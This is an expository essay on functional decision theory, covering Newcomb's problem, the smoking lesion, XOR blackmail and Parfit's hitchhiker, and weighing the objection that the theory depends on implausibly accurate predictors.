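# Functional decision theory and the objection that it rests on speculation about superintelligent predictors

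## Newcomb's problem and what functional decision theory recommends

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice, meaning what an agent should do given what she believes and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) is the fullest statement of the theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it to academic philosophers in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

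Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should look for the best output of her decision procedure rather than the best single act. In everyday choices, both approaches recommend the same act. Their recommendations can differ when somebody has predicted the choice and already acted on the prediction, so most arguments for FDT use stories about predictors, some of them nearly infallible. Critics object that nobody has met such a predictor and that a theory of rationality should not rest on one. The strength of that objection depends on what the stories contain and what an FDT agent does in them.

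### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these stories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has been right in 99% of its many past forecasts. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B.

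Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) later put the predictor's accuracy at 90%, and Yudkowsky and Soares, whose numbers are used here, put it at 99%. The dollars stand for utility, which is how much the agent values an outcome.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Her choice today has no effect on a deposit made yesterday. Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. Box B alone is then worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both. Decision theorists call this an argument from dominance. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. But a competent predictor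 can anticipate this choice, so the CDT agent nearly always finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. Learning that she had taken only box B would make her 99% confident that it was full, for an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning that she had taken both boxes would leave a 1% chance that box B was full, for an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only box B and usually leaves with $1,000,000.

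Defenders of taking both boxes usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person should not feel refuted when somebody pays others to be foolish. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) compares this reading of the problem to a rich being paying people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who will predictably take one box, however she arrives at that choice.

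### The smoking lesion

EDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem, but CDT does better in a case the philosopher Brian Skyrms described in 1980. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion, not smoking, causes lung cancer, and the same lesion makes people love smoking. Lung cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The agent cannot find out whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

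A CDT agent smokes, since smoking does not harm her arteries. An EDT agent refrains by the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem, since the news that she refrains is worth $990,000 and the news that she smokes is worth $11,000. She gives up a harmless pleasure for the sake of good news, which the philosopher David Lewis called managing the news. Because real smoking does cause cancer, Yudkowsky prefers a version about chewing gum, in which gum protects the throat. Among carriers of a certain gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die of throat abscesses; among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers as a group still die far more often, because the gene also makes its carriers want to chew.

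In both the lesion case and Newcomb's problem, something the agent cannot physically affect determines whether she gets $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the cases alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and not smoking. But the agent who does best across the two problems takes one box and smokes.

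Yudkowsky distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem by asking what a CDT agent would commit to in advance. She would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made the forecast, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would decline a binding commitment not to smoke, because it could not remove a lesion. So even someone who considers only causal effects has reason to treat the cases differently. FDT is an attempt to act on that difference without needing the commitment.

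### Choosing the output of a function

Unlike a lesion, a predictor works out what the agent will decide. To make this difference precise, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, called her decision function, which maps beliefs, goals and observations to a choice. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of the 2017 article, traces the word "functional" to this idea. A function always has the same output for a given input. For example, any working machine that adds 6288 and 1048 will get 7336, whenever it does the sum.

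Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048. They may differ in design, and they aren't physically connected. Someone who sees 7336 on one screen can still be almost certain that the other shows the same number, because both calculators compute the same sum. The small remaining doubt is that a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit.

Yudkowsky had pushed the example further in 2010. He put one calculator in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987, timed so that no signal could pass between them. An observer has checked both machines transistor by transistor but has not done the multiplication. She knows only that the answer is 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 50%. If she treated the displays as independent, she would give a 25% chance to 669186 in Mongolia together with 669168 on Neptune. She would be foolish to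 bet on that at those odds. Full knowledge of the physical starting conditions would remove any correlation between two distant dice rolls, but it does not remove the correlation between the calculators, because the observer still does not know the result of a computation that both machines perform. Yudkowsky concluded that a faithful diagram of the situation needs a separate node for that result, besides the nodes for the machines and for the factory that made them.

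Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two systems that compute the same function, so that their outputs match for logical and not only causal reasons. They count ordinary causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else had the display been different. Mere correlation is not enough: if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

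The predictor's model and the agent are related in the same way as the two calculators. The model can be a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If it is good, it produces the same choice that the agent will make. Flaws in the model or randomness in the agent weaken the dependence but don't eliminate it.

An FDT agent therefore evaluates each available choice by supposing that her decision function returns it. She supposes that everything that depends subjunctively on the function changes to match, which in Newcomb's problem means both her act and the forecast, and she holds the rest of the world fixed. She then calculates the expected value of each choice and picks the one with the highest.

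The three theories share a single formula for expected value and disagree about what should go into it. Write V for the value of the outcome and E for expectation, and read the upright bar as "given". The expression do(X = x) stands for an operation from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl: set the variable X to x, update whatever lies downstream of X, and leave everything else alone. With the observations left out, the agent picks the act a that maximises

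- in EDT: E(V | Act = a)
- in CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))
- in FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence. CDT and FDT apply the same operation at different points in the graph. The CDT agent sets the node for her physical act, and since the forecast is not downstream of that node, the chance of a full box stays at p. The FDT agent sets the node for her function's output, which has arrows to both the act and the forecast. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." If the output is one box, box B is full with probability 0.99 and the expected value is $990,000. If it is two boxes, the probability is 0.01 and the expected value is $11,000, so the FDT agent takes one box.

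EDT yields the same figures, but FDT gets them by imagining what would follow from each output of the agent's decision function, not by treating the act as news. The FDT agent need not believe in backward causation. She can hold ordinary views about physics and agree that no signal runs from her hand to yesterday's deposit. Even once she knows that she is a one-boxer, and so that the million is almost certainly there, she would not change her mind and take both boxes. She can only imagine taking both by imagining that the function returns "both", and in that case the predictor has most likely left box B empty. This is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible, since a fixed function cannot return what it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

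In the graph for the smoking lesion problem, by contrast, an arrow runs from the function to the act, but none runs from the function to the lesion or the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the lesion acts through the agent's desires. She values smoking if she has the lesion and mildly dislikes it if she doesn't, and she does not know which set of desires she has. Let p now be the probability that she has the lesion. Supposing that the function returns "smoke" rather than "refrain" changes neither p nor her risk of cancer. It changes only the pleasure she expects, which makes smoking better by p × $1,000. The FDT agent therefore smokes, following the same rule that leads her to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

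The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out a weakness in this example. An agent who knows her own inclinations gains no further evidence from her act, because the urge to smoke, the "tickle", already gives her all the evidence that smoking would. An EDT agent who reasons this way also smokes, but the same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point and add that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them could not exist. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it.

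MIRI replaces the lesion problem with one called XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest but greedy predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, drafts a letter asking for $1,000 and sends it only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. The letter explains these terms. An EDT agent who receives it pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound, and knowing herself better does not change her decision. MIRI argues that an FDT agent would consider each case separately. If there are termites, she loses $1,000,000 whatever she is disposed to do. If there are none, a disposition to pay brings the letter and costs her $1,000, while a disposition to refuse costs her nothing. She therefore refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, for the simpler reason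 that her money cannot affect an infestation. This case makes a better argument against EDT, but unlike the lesion problem it requires a predictor.

### Acts and policies

In the problems so far, FDT agrees with either CDT or EDT. It disagrees with both when the agent can see what the predictor has done. In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. In this case, the agent looks and sees the million in box B.

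A CDT agent takes both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An EDT agent does too, because she has already seen the money and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The FDT agent takes only the $1,000,000.

This is because she treats observations differently from a CDT or EDT agent, who sees a full box, rules out every possibility in which it is empty, and chooses among what remains. An FDT agent learns from the observation that she is computing what her function returns on the input "full". The predictor computed that same output before filling anything, so if she supposes that the output is "both", she must also suppose that she would most likely be looking at an empty box.

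The comparison is easier to follow in terms of policies, which are rules that fix in advance how to act on each possible observation. This problem has four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, their expected values are as follows.

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| take B alone | take both | $990,010 |
| take B alone | take B alone | $990,000 |
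| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B alone | $10,010 |

The policy in the top row earns, on average, $990,000 from the 99% of cases in which the predictor correctly expects the agent to leave box A and so fills box B, plus $10 from the 1% in which the predictor errs and she takes the $1,000 in box A. An agent who follows this policy gives up $1,000 each time she faces a full box, but she faces one ninety-nine times as often as someone who would take both. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT ranges over acts, but in two notes they say they prefer a formulation that ranges over policies. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents, and they left it out to keep the exposition simple.

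Leaving $1,000 in plain view seems perverse to most people, and the 2017 paper notes that two-boxing is the common verdict here. It replies that the same people often judge the other way about a problem with the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nobody can enforce the promise, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent would not pay because paying would gain her nothing, and an EDT agent would not pay because paying would be no evidence of a better outcome. Both know this about themselves in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. An FDT agent would pay, so she usually gets the lift. The ride corresponds to the full box B, and the fare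 to the $1,000 in box A.

The hitchhiker comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the other driver is an ordinary stranger and the penalty is only a night in the desert. The stranded man is a bad liar, so a blush or his tone of voice gives him away even though the driver has no gift for detecting lies. Similarly, according to an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a driver "fairly good at reading faces" may be enough to make the problem matter.

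Parfit agreed that the stranded man would be better off as a trustworthy person, and that it would be rational for him to become one if he could. But he denied that this makes every act that flows from such a disposition rational. In his example, an armed robber in a man's house threatens to shoot his children, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not.

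That directly challenges one of the arguments in the 2017 paper. CDT and EDT agents who knew in advance that they would face the transparent-box problem would bind themselves to take one box, and Yudkowsky and Soares reason that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Parfit's drugged man shows that this step needs support. The parallel is imperfect, since much of what the man does is a side effect of the drug, whereas paying is what the driver forecasts, and nobody can get the ride without being disposed to pay. Still, the claim that it is beneficial to be someone who does a certain thing is separate from the claim that doing it is rational. A second argument in the paper concerns information: an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B, and it seems odd that a rational agent should expect to be worse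 off for knowing more. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments draw their force from a third, that FDT agents end up with more utility. Someone who agrees with Parfit that an act can be rational even when the disposition to do it is unprofitable will not find that decisive.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

Much of this took shape on internet forums before it reached journals. Yudkowsky was already discussing what he called timeless decision theory when Wei Dai posted his own proposal on the forum LessWrong, on 13 August 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky answered a question from Dai with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Its one-sentence version is that an agent should choose as though she controlled the logical output of the abstract computation she carries out. The long 2010 paper added the diagrams, which have an extra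 node for a computation's result.

Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory. In the wording of LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the optimal agent is the one with the best policy, as her prior beliefs rate it. "Prior" means before any observation, hence the name. Dai's first version selected an output for the particular input received, and he later corrected it so that the agent selects the whole mapping at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put the corrected rule into symbols. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

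EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history if she implements f. She finds the mapping f* with the highest total and, when an input X arrives, returns f*(X). The calculation of EU(f) makes no use of X. In the transparent-box problem this is the table above, drawn up before she looks.

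*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) singled out two ideas from this work as promising: selecting policies, and reasoning about what would follow if a computation had a different output. FDT combines them. Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's post and the 2010 paper among its forerunners, along with work by academic philosophers such as David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn. According to MIRI, the *Journal of Philosophy* article came from material cut from early drafts of the 2017 paper. Research on the updateless branch continues in papers such as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025), which studies when updateless agents would keep their own properties over time.

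### The predictors in the 2017 paper

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss two further problems, Death in Damascus and mechanical blackmail. In Death in Damascus, Death has foreseen where the agent will be tomorrow and will meet her there. She can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. A CDT agent who expects to stay wants to flee, but once she expects to flee, she wants to stay. The FDT agent sees that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. In mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has a program that, once started, will publish a secret unless the agent sends $1,000. Publication would cost the agent and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each. The blackmailer starts the program only after forecasting that the agent will pay. The FDT agent is disposed to refuse, so the blackmailer never starts it.

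| Problem | Who predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | a predictor with a long record | 99% |
| Transparent boxes | the same predictor | 99% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | a driver who detects lies | 99% |
| XOR blackmail | an honest, greedy letter-writer | perfect |
| Death in Damascus | Death, with an appointment book | perfect |
| Mechanical blackmail | a blackmailer with a program | perfect, then slightly fallible |

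Perfect prediction matters less here than the table might suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they made the XOR blackmailer infallible to simplify the exposition, and that a fallible one is easy to substitute. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a similar note saying that little would be lost if Death were only a nearly perfect predictor. One problem in the 2017 paper, a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, has no predictor.

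None of these predictors has to be superintelligent. The driver and the blackmailers could be humans with an unusual talent, and the 2017 paper doesn't explain how Newcomb's predictor achieved its 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky's earlier paper, from 2010, by contrast, opens with "a superintelligence from another galaxy" that comes to Earth, offers people the two boxes, and has been right in each of a thousand games. MIRI's announcement of the 2017 paper calls the predictor Omega, a name that does not appear in the paper itself.

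## The case that the theory rests on speculative predictors

The complaint about speculative predictors is almost as old as the published version of Newcomb's problem. Nozick (1969) partly invited it by suggesting, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, that "one might tell a science-fiction story about a being from another planet" to account for the predictor. Four decades later, Yudkowsky told a similar story about a superintelligence from another galaxy.

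Critics of FDT have a serious argument that it rests on speculative predictors. FDT and CDT recommend different acts only when something besides the agent's own act depends on her decision function, and the best-known examples involve somebody who predicts a considered choice with at least 99% accuracy. Nobody has met such a predictor, so the calculations that favour FDT rest on an accuracy figure that its advocates stipulated. An agent who acts on those calculations has to give up a well-understood rule for one that needs an unfinished account of counterpossibles, and she will never be in a position to collect the winnings that are supposed to justify the change.

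People who argue this way tend to run four claims together:

1. No such predictor exists, so advice about how to deal with one is idle.
2. Nobody can tell the story of the predictor coherently, so intuitions about it prove nothing.
3. FDT agents earn more utility only in a world well stocked with predictors.
4. The theory borrows its importance from forecasts about future AI.

Someone can hold one of these claims without the others. The charge of incoherence even conflicts with the point about earnings, because if the story makes no sense, nobody can say how well FDT agents would do in a world where it came true.

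### No such predictor exists

This argument assumes that no predictor accurate enough for the thought experiments has existed or will exist, and that advice about choices nobody faces is worthless. If both premises hold, FDT might still be correct, but nobody would gain by adopting it. The argument wouldn't favor CDT either, since CDT's advice to take both boxes would be just as useless.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, accepts the first premise. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) he calls the situation in Newcomb's problem "science-fictional" and says that no real person has been in it or ever will be. Neal notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that Ahmed wrote this about a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. Ahmed still uses the problem to compare EDT with CDT, so he presumably rejects the second premise and thinks an imaginary case can test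 a theory.

José Luis Bermúdez gave a reason in 2018 to expect that no real case will turn up. He counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. Gallow explains his reasoning with a variant of the story in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the volume that contains Bermúdez's essay. An evil genius gives the agent an envelope containing a cheque, which she keeps whatever she does next. She can then pay the genius £1,000 or refuse. The genius scanned her brain years ago to predict her choice, and wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if the prediction was that she would pay and for £1,000 if it was that she would refuse. The genius has been right about 60% of the time with thousands of earlier players.

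According to Bermúdez, an agent in any realistic case like this can get hold of all the readily available information about the forecast before she decides. Suppose she knows that she is the sort of person who hangs on to her money. She can already infer that the cheque is probably small, and actually refusing to pay tells her nothing further. In symbols, the probability of a state S given an act A is the same as the plain probability of S:

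Pr(S | A) = Pr(S).

EDT then joins CDT in advising her to keep the £1,000. This extends the tickle defence, which Eells devised for smokers, to everybody who faces a real forecast. Bermúdez closes by challenging his opponents to supply "a fully described decision problem" that meets the conditions, with a convincing explanation of how a rational person could arrive at the required probabilities. Neal takes up the challenge with a predictor who sorts people into statistical categories.

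Gallow expects readers to find Bermúdez's position surprising at first. A voter who goes to the polls seems to get evidence that people like her are going too, and a Calvinist who resists temptation gets evidence that God has already chosen him for heaven. Bermúdez agrees that people face these choices but denies that EDT and CDT disagree about them.

Bermúdez's argument is weaker against FDT than it might seem. An FDT agent does not treat her act as evidence, so learning about her own inclinations need not lead her to choose as CDT recommends. In the transparent-box problem, EDT and CDT recommend the same choice and FDT recommends a different one. This is not a Newcomb problem by Bermúdez's definition, so his argument doesn't apply to it. To use his conclusion against FDT, a critic would also have to show that real forecasts depend too weakly on people's decision functions to matter.

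Nearly all of this literature is about the dispute between EDT and CDT. Very few writers have made this objection in print to FDT or updateless decision theory by name. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz comes closest in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He remarks that Newcomb's problem, with opaque or transparent boxes, "practically never arises in worlds like ours". But this is an aside in a long list of complaints, most of which would stand even if predictors were everywhere. He also says that cases with the structure of blackmail or the twin prisoner's dilemma "arguably come up a lot", and did so during human evolution. On his account, the first premise is true of Newcomb's problem but doubtful for the wider class of problems, which Yudkowsky and Soares call common.

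The abstract of an undated talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, makes the same complaint more generally. The speaker argues that cases where decision rules disagree are rare, and that people can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem's description. The criticism covers "a class of rivals" to the causal and evidential rules, but the abstract does not mention FDT. Some commenters on internet forums more bluntly call Omega physically impossible and ask why anyone should care about updateless decision theory.

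### The story cannot be told coherently

A more radical critic holds that an intuition about a case is evidence only if the case could occur, and that Newcomb's problem could not. This objection would do far more harm than the charge of idleness, because Newcomb's problem would then have no right answer. FDT could no longer claim credit for taking one box there while also smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and CDT's defenders could no longer claim that taking both boxes is correct.

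Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, took this view long before FDT. In a passage that Neal quotes, he concluded that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything a reader would naturally take Newcomb's problem to specify. He also thought it pointless to ask what the agent should do if the agent's existing character already determines what he will do, though he softened this for choices that are not rigidly determined. Bermúdez shared Mackie's suspicion of the problem but was not convinced that he had covered every possibility. This is a real weakness, because Mackie's conclusion requires ruling out every conceivable situation.

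In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (2003), Maitzen and Wilson locate the trouble in the agent's beliefs. They point out that she faces Newcomb's choice only if she believes that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction of what she will do. Her circumstances therefore include a belief about a prediction of her choice in those same circumstances. They argue that trying to spell this out produces a vicious regress. But plenty of ordinary situations have this circular structure. Two chess players each know the rules and know that the other knows them, and they can start playing without first writing out an endless description of what each knows.

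Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb’s Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees that there is a circle but thinks it perfectly intelligible, and paradoxical for that reason. He takes his cue from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 2004 stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's staircase, which climbs without a break and ends where it began. In Slezak's view the agent is playing a prisoner's dilemma against herself, with the predictor as a mirror. He writes the problem as a pair of sentences:

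- (a) I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- (b) The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Putting (b) into (a) gives "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which has the same form as the liar paradox, the sentence that asserts its own falsehood. Slezak concludes that the problem needs dissolving and has no bearing on rationality.

The derivation is valid, but it describes an agent who must do the opposite of what the demon predicts, and Newcomb's problem doesn't require that of anyone. The demon can foresee that someone will take one box, and she can then take it without contradiction. Slezak is partly right, because only a person who defies the forecast wins the top prize of $1,001,000, and the thought of that prize is part of what draws people to take both boxes. But wanting to be an exception is not contradictory if exceptions occur. His substitution works only if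 the demon never errs, and in his own version of the story it errs 5% of the time.

Slezak also describes a way to build the predictor. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person becomes aware of deciding, and a computer could use that signal to fill the box or leave it empty. He says this would present a subject with "exactly the same choice problem", which is hard to reconcile with his view that no causal structure fits the story. Neal finds the gap between prediction and choice ridiculously short, because EDT and CDT conflict only if the agent has time to think after the predictor has finished.

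A milder version of the charge is that Newcomb's problem leaves something out. In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), David Wolpert and Gregory Benford translate the problem into Bayes nets, diagrams that show which probabilities depend on which. They find that the arguments for taking one box and for taking two assume different and incompatible nets, so the two sides are talking about different games. Neal replies that one of these games can't be Newcomb's, because its prediction is statistically independent of the choice and so its predictor has no skill. The prediction can be correlated with the choice without the choice causing it, and a causal decision theorist doesn't have to deny the correlation.

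The philosopher Isaac Levi found a more troublesome gap in 1975. If 9,900 out of 10,000 players take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time, yet every player who takes one box finds it empty. This predictor fits Yudkowsky and Soares's description of one that has "been correct 99% of the time," but an agent facing it should take both boxes. Their arithmetic assumes, without stating it, that the predictor is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take two.

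### Specifying an imperfect predictor

Neal gives the fuller description needed to fill gaps like Levi's. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines the players, who include careful thinkers and people who might choose either way, and fills the boxes. Each player then has plenty of time to think, may change her mind, and plays only once. The prediction is correct with probability R, both for players who take one box and for those who take two.

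That last condition rules out a predictor who always forecasts "both", but it is not quite enough. Suppose every player chooses with a random device, and half the devices are set to an 80% chance of one box and half to a 20% chance. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, and who forecasts the likelier choice for each, will correctly predict 80% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers. But a player who has set her device at 80%, and knows how the predictor works, can deduce that box B is full before the device gives its answer, so she learns nothing more about the money from whether she ends up with one box or two. Neal therefore adds that a player's confidence in the forecast should stay at R whichever choice she considers, given everything she knows, including how her own deliberation is going. He allows a small margin either way, since no real player could know R exactly.

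Bermúdez would say that real people can't meet this extra condition. That is a fair reason to doubt that the problem ever occurs, but it doesn't show that the problem is incoherent. Gallow's evil genius meets the condition by stipulation, and the stipulations are consistent with each other. She is right 60% of the time both about people who pay and about people who don't, and the agent is 60% sure of the forecast either way.

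The predictor doesn't need a mysterious method either. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a post on Schwarz's blog about Ahmed's book, an experimenter gives the agent a pill that stops her forming new memories for a few minutes. He then shows her a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque one. The contents of whatever she takes will go to her favourite charity. He tells her that she took the same pill and heard the same offer yesterday. He has put $1,000 in the opaque box if she took only that box yesterday, and nothing if she took both. People tend to make the same choice when they have the same information and don't remember the first occasion, so yesterday's choice is a good forecast of today's. The same decision function also produces both choices from almost the same inputs, which is the feature that matters most for FDT.

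An infallible predictor is harder to defend. Neal leaves it aside because he doesn't see how one is possible, or how a player could be certain she was facing one. Advocates of FDT lose little by dropping it, since they had already said that fallible predictors would serve them nearly as well. A reader of the LessWrong discussion *Is Omega Impossible?* likewise replies that a predictor with 99% accuracy leaves the problem much the same. In a later article, *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that people who think so are under a well-documented cognitive illusion. Slezak applied the same diagnosis to Newcomb's problem as a whole.

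This answers the charge of incoherence, but the critic can still pose a dilemma. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. He presumed that if it were right only 60% of the time, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". If he was right, the case for taking one box appeals to people only when the predictor is nearly perfect, which is hard to believe, and not when it is modestly accurate, which is easy to believe. Nozick was guessing about what people would choose, as was Neal, who recommends taking both boxes in the 60% case but thinks many people would take one.

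### FDT earns more only among predictors

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility. How much utility an agent gets over a lifetime depends on which problems she meets and how often. Someone who thinks that few real outcomes depend on forecasts can accept every payoff in the 2017 paper and still deny that FDT agents do better in the actual world. With the usual figures, an FDT agent can expect $979,000 more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. If one choice in a million has that form, the advantage averages about 98 cents a choice, and a slight disadvantage elsewhere would cancel it. This would remove the main reason FDT's advocates give for preferring it, though it would not show that FDT gives wrong advice.

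The advocates' wording leaves room for this objection. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives "the presence of accurate predictors" as an example of where FDT agents outperform the others. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory wins in every setting, since somebody could always punish the followers of one theory. They claim superiority only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This claim concerns performance within each problem, so it is compatible with any view about how often the problems occur. They consider a sceptic who distrusts results from "hand-picked dilemmas", but their sceptic thinks FDT agents are deluded about causation. They answer that CDT agents are no less deluded, which does not address a sceptic whose concern is how often such dilemmas occur.

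Schwarz argues that the comparison between FDT and CDT depends on the environment, on how one measures success and on what the agents care about. To make an agent prosper in a world like ours, an engineer could build one that follows CDT and cares about other people. If a prisoner minds her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent becomes the better act by CDT's own standard. Similarly, a proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit will refuse without FDT. On this view, FDT has real benefits in common situations, but other designs can have them too. Schwarz is the best-known critic to mention the rarity of predictors, yet he concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, even in a world like ours. He therefore does not hold that FDT is beneficial only where predictors are common.

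In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) jokingly offers the actual world as a counterexample to FDT's winning record, because academic philosophers will think its followers silly and make them sad. The joke shows that the rewards for holding a theory can come from anywhere. But this critic does not use rarity as an objection. Bentham's Bulldog describes an imaginary case in which FDT appears to give terrible advice, with a predictor that is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and insists that it doesn't matter how rare the case is. Anyone who dismisses Newcomb's problem because its predictor is implausibly accurate must also give up this case as an objection to FDT.

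### The theory borrows its importance from forecasts about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares end their paper by arguing that the choice between decision theories matters especially in computer science, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. They expect AI systems to enter Newcomb-like problems with one another frequently as these systems become more common, and programmers who act on predictions about a system's behaviour are likely to put it into more of these problems.

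The critic argues first that human beings seldom face such problems, so the theory's practical importance has to come from machines, and second that nobody can be confident what situations future machines will face. If both premises are right, a person who doubts the forecast has no practical reason to adopt FDT. FDT could still be correct, since a theory can be right about situations that never become common. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first premise, and their other examples at the end of the paper are a voter and someone trying to keep up a gym habit.

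Bentham's Bulldog makes an objection that would hold even if the forecast came true. Decision theories are about which choices are rational, not how to program an AI. By Parfit's reasoning, an engineer might do well to give a machine the disposition to take one box even if taking one box is irrational. Someone who accepts this distinction will think that a future full of predictors would make FDT useful to engineers without settling the philosophical dispute. Those who reject it still need the forecast to be right, which can be checked by comparing the 2017 prediction about how AI systems would interact with the systems people have built since.

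## The case that weak prediction is enough

Defenders of FDT can grant that nobody has met a near-perfect predictor without giving up the theory. FDT is a conditional rule, so it doesn't assume that such a predictor exists. It differs from CDT by taking into account how other things, such as predictions, depend on the agent's decision function, and even a very weak dependence can change which choice is best.

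### What FDT recommends when nobody predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition under which all three theories agree. Suppose that whatever is correlated with the agent's act, apart from the output of her own decision function, is correlated with it because the act causes it. Then for every act a,

E(V | Act = a) = E(V | do(Act = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)).

A commuter must choose between a bus that makes her late one day in five and a train that makes her late one day in twenty. Nobody has predicted her choice, and nothing that makes her prefer the bus also makes the bus late. To evaluate the train, evidential decision theory considers the news that she took it, causal decision theory considers an intervention that puts her on it, and functional decision theory supposes that her decision function returned "train". Each gives her a 5% chance of being late, so she takes the train whichever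 theory she follows.

CDT and FDT agree under a weaker condition, which is that nothing the agent cares about depends on her decision function except through her act. In the smoking lesion problem, the first of the three expectations differs from the other two, but the CDT and FDT agents both smoke.

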